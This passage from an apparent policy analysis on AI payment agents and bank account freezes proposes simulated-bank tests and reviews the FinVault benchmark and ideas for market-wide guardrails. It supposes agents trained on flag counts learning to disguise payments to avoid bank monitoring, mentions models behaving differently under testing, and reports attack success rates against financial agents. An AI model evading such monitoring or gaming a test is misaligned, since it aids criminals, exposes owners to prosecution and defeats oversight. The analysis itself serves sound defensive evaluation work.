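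The damage would extend beyond the honest customer, because criminals could use the same agent. In the earlier calculation, the bank's software flags 80 of 100 illicit payments and about 5,000 lawful ones. If the trained agents made every payment ten times less likely to be flagged, the software would flag 8 illicit payments and about 500 lawful ones. False flags would fall by 90 percent, but missed illicit payments would rise from 20 to 92. The share of flags that are correct would stay at 1.6 percent, so a bank that tracked only that figure would not notice the problem.

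The owner could get into trouble too. In the United States, arranging cash transactions to avoid the reporting duty is a crime even if the money was obtained legally. A bank that discovered the disguise would also have a much stronger reason than before to freeze the account.

No published experiment seems to show a payment agent learning to do this, so the danger is inferred from how such training works. But Nannini and colleagues list, among the main compliance problems for agents in the EU, the risk that reinforcement learning leads agents to evade human oversight. A safer design would leave flags out of the training score and reward accurate, complete payment information instead. Owners can check any change to an agent's payment habits simply by asking whether they would be willing to explain it to the bank.

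### A test that includes the bank

An ordinary test of a payment agent ends when the right payee has received the right amount. A test of downstream effects would have to continue after that and simulate how the bank reacts to the payment.

The simulated bank would hold the company's accounts and its scheduled payroll. It would review payments after settlement, freeze some accounts after varying delays, and send the agent only the vague codes a real bank would send. A simulated analyst would lift a freeze if convincing documents arrived in time. The tester would run each task with and without the freeze and compare the results.

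| Measure | How to count it | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | From the freeze until the agent's software has evidence of it | 1 hour 40 minutes, if the sixth payment goes out |
| Payments missed | Payments due during the freeze that fail | Two, the sixth payment and the payroll |
| Delay to people | Number of people multiplied by days of delay | 40 person-days, if wages arrive on Tuesday |
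| Time to restored service | From the freeze until essential payments can go out by a permitted route | About 73 hours, if a fallback becomes available at 17:00 on Monday |
| Further restrictions | Other accounts frozen because of the first freeze | One, if the agent tries the second account |

Time to restored service is different from the length of the freeze, because the account may stay frozen for weeks while wages go out through the fallback from Monday evening. This distinction follows the UK approach, which puts the service ahead of the system behind it.

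Testers would have to impose freezes instead of waiting for them. If the bank flagged 0.5 percent of payments and one flag in 25 led to a freeze, one payment in 5,000 would lead to a freeze, and observing 100 freezes would take half a million simulated payments. Imposing freezes would quickly show how well the agent and its owner cope, but not how often real freezes happen.

The score should not include the number of flags, because developers would then train their agents to trigger fewer. An agent may also behave better in the test than in use. Breeden mentions evidence that some models behave differently under testing. Testers could reduce this risk by hiding the freeze among many ordinary tasks.

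The results would depend heavily on how realistic the simulated bank was. Real banks could help by publishing typical review times and the share of freezes they lift, without revealing their rules. They could also run such a test themselves. DORA's list of suitable tests already includes scenario-based and end-to-end testing, so a bank could send a batch of lawful agent payments through a copy of its systems. Tests that imitate attackers would be less suitable because the tester plays a criminal.

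### What existing benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most realistic for financial agents. Its 31 scenarios are based on real regulatory cases, including four about payments and settlement and six about compliance and money laundering. The agents can change the databases they work with, so researchers can check what an agent did instead of relying on what it wrote.

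FinVault contains 856 attempts to manipulate the agent and 107 legitimate requests. The attacks succeeded 50 percent of the time against the weakest of ten models and 6.7 percent against the strongest. Developers have since released newer models, so these rates may be out of date.

The benchmark's legitimate requests are most like correct payments, but Yang and colleagues use them to test whether safety filters wrongly block the agent. Those false alarms happen before the agent acts, whereas the bank's flag in the example comes five minutes afterward. The benchmark's main measures are successful attacks, false alarms and the amount of text the models process, none of which covers a later account freeze or a missed payroll.

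Yang and colleagues also compare FinVault with six earlier benchmarks on five features, such as whether the tasks have several steps and whether the setting is financial. None of the five is about how another institution later reacts. Existing benchmarks therefore seem to leave this out, though FinVault's databases, permission checks and audit logs would be a good base for adding it. A second program could read the payment records, impose a freeze and let the scenario run until Monday.

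### Would market-wide guardrails help?

Some people have suggested controls for the whole market instead of for each agent. In *When the regulator moves faster than the law*, Hellum (2026), who works for a compliance software company, writes that Breeden put market-wide guardrails "on the table". Breeden's speech of 30 June 2026 is more cautious and concerns trading. It describes simulations that the Bank of England is developing with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of trading agents make them herd. That work could also explore "whether guardrails are needed", similar to the circuit breakers that halt a falling stock market.

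For payments, Breeden raises other issues: how users give consent to an agent, who is liable for mistaken or fraudulent transactions, and how to stop companies from building incompatible systems. She does not propose a market-wide stop for payments. Such a stop would probably do harm because it would delay many people's bill payments and wages at once.

A circuit breaker on automatic freezes would make more sense. In the earlier example with 10,000 agents, a bank normally gets about 50 flags, but a habit shared by the agents could produce 10,000. If the bank suspended automatic freezes whenever one rule produced more than 500 flags in an afternoon, ordinary days would be unaffected, and most of the 10,000 accounts would stay open while analysts looked for the cause. Any criminals among the account holders could move their money in the meantime, though the bank could limit this by placing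 holds on only the largest payments.

Breeden also asks whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in a programme that Ukraine's banks launched in 2022. She has cyberattacks in mind. This arrangement would help if the manufacturer's whole bank went offline, but the substitute bank would presumably have to respect an existing freeze.

### Would new rules duplicate old ones?

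Banks can reasonably object that they already report a great deal. Nannini and colleagues count eight sets of EU legislation that can apply to an agent's provider alongside the AI Act. Regulators have also been merging duties. DORA handles payment incidents through the same process as ICT incidents, and the FCA merged its regime for payment firms into the new one to avoid duplication. Existing law can also punish bad freezes, as the Bank of America case showed.

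Treating every freeze as an incident would also overwhelm incident reporting. The UK has about 17 times as many consent requests each year as the whole EU financial sector had major incidents in 2025. The ESAs already find that firms and countries apply the new reporting rules differently, and a vague new category would make this worse.

The objection is strong against a separate regime for AI agents, but weaker against filling a specific gap. Supervisors could not learn from any existing incident report how many lawful accounts a bank had frozen automatically, or for how long. Banks could add three figures to a report they already file: the number of automatic freezes, the number they later lifted without reporting the customer, and how long those lifted freezes typically lasted. Supervisors would have to keep the figures confidential or publish only totals, so that no customer could infer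 a suspicion from them.

Hellum raises a different concern, that supervision based on judgement gives firms speed but less legal certainty. This concern applies to the word "unplanned" in DORA. A supervisor could decide case by case whether a mass freeze was an incident, but banks would learn the answer only afterwards. Published guidance with a few worked examples, including one in which the monitoring rule operated exactly as written, would settle most of the doubt without a new law.
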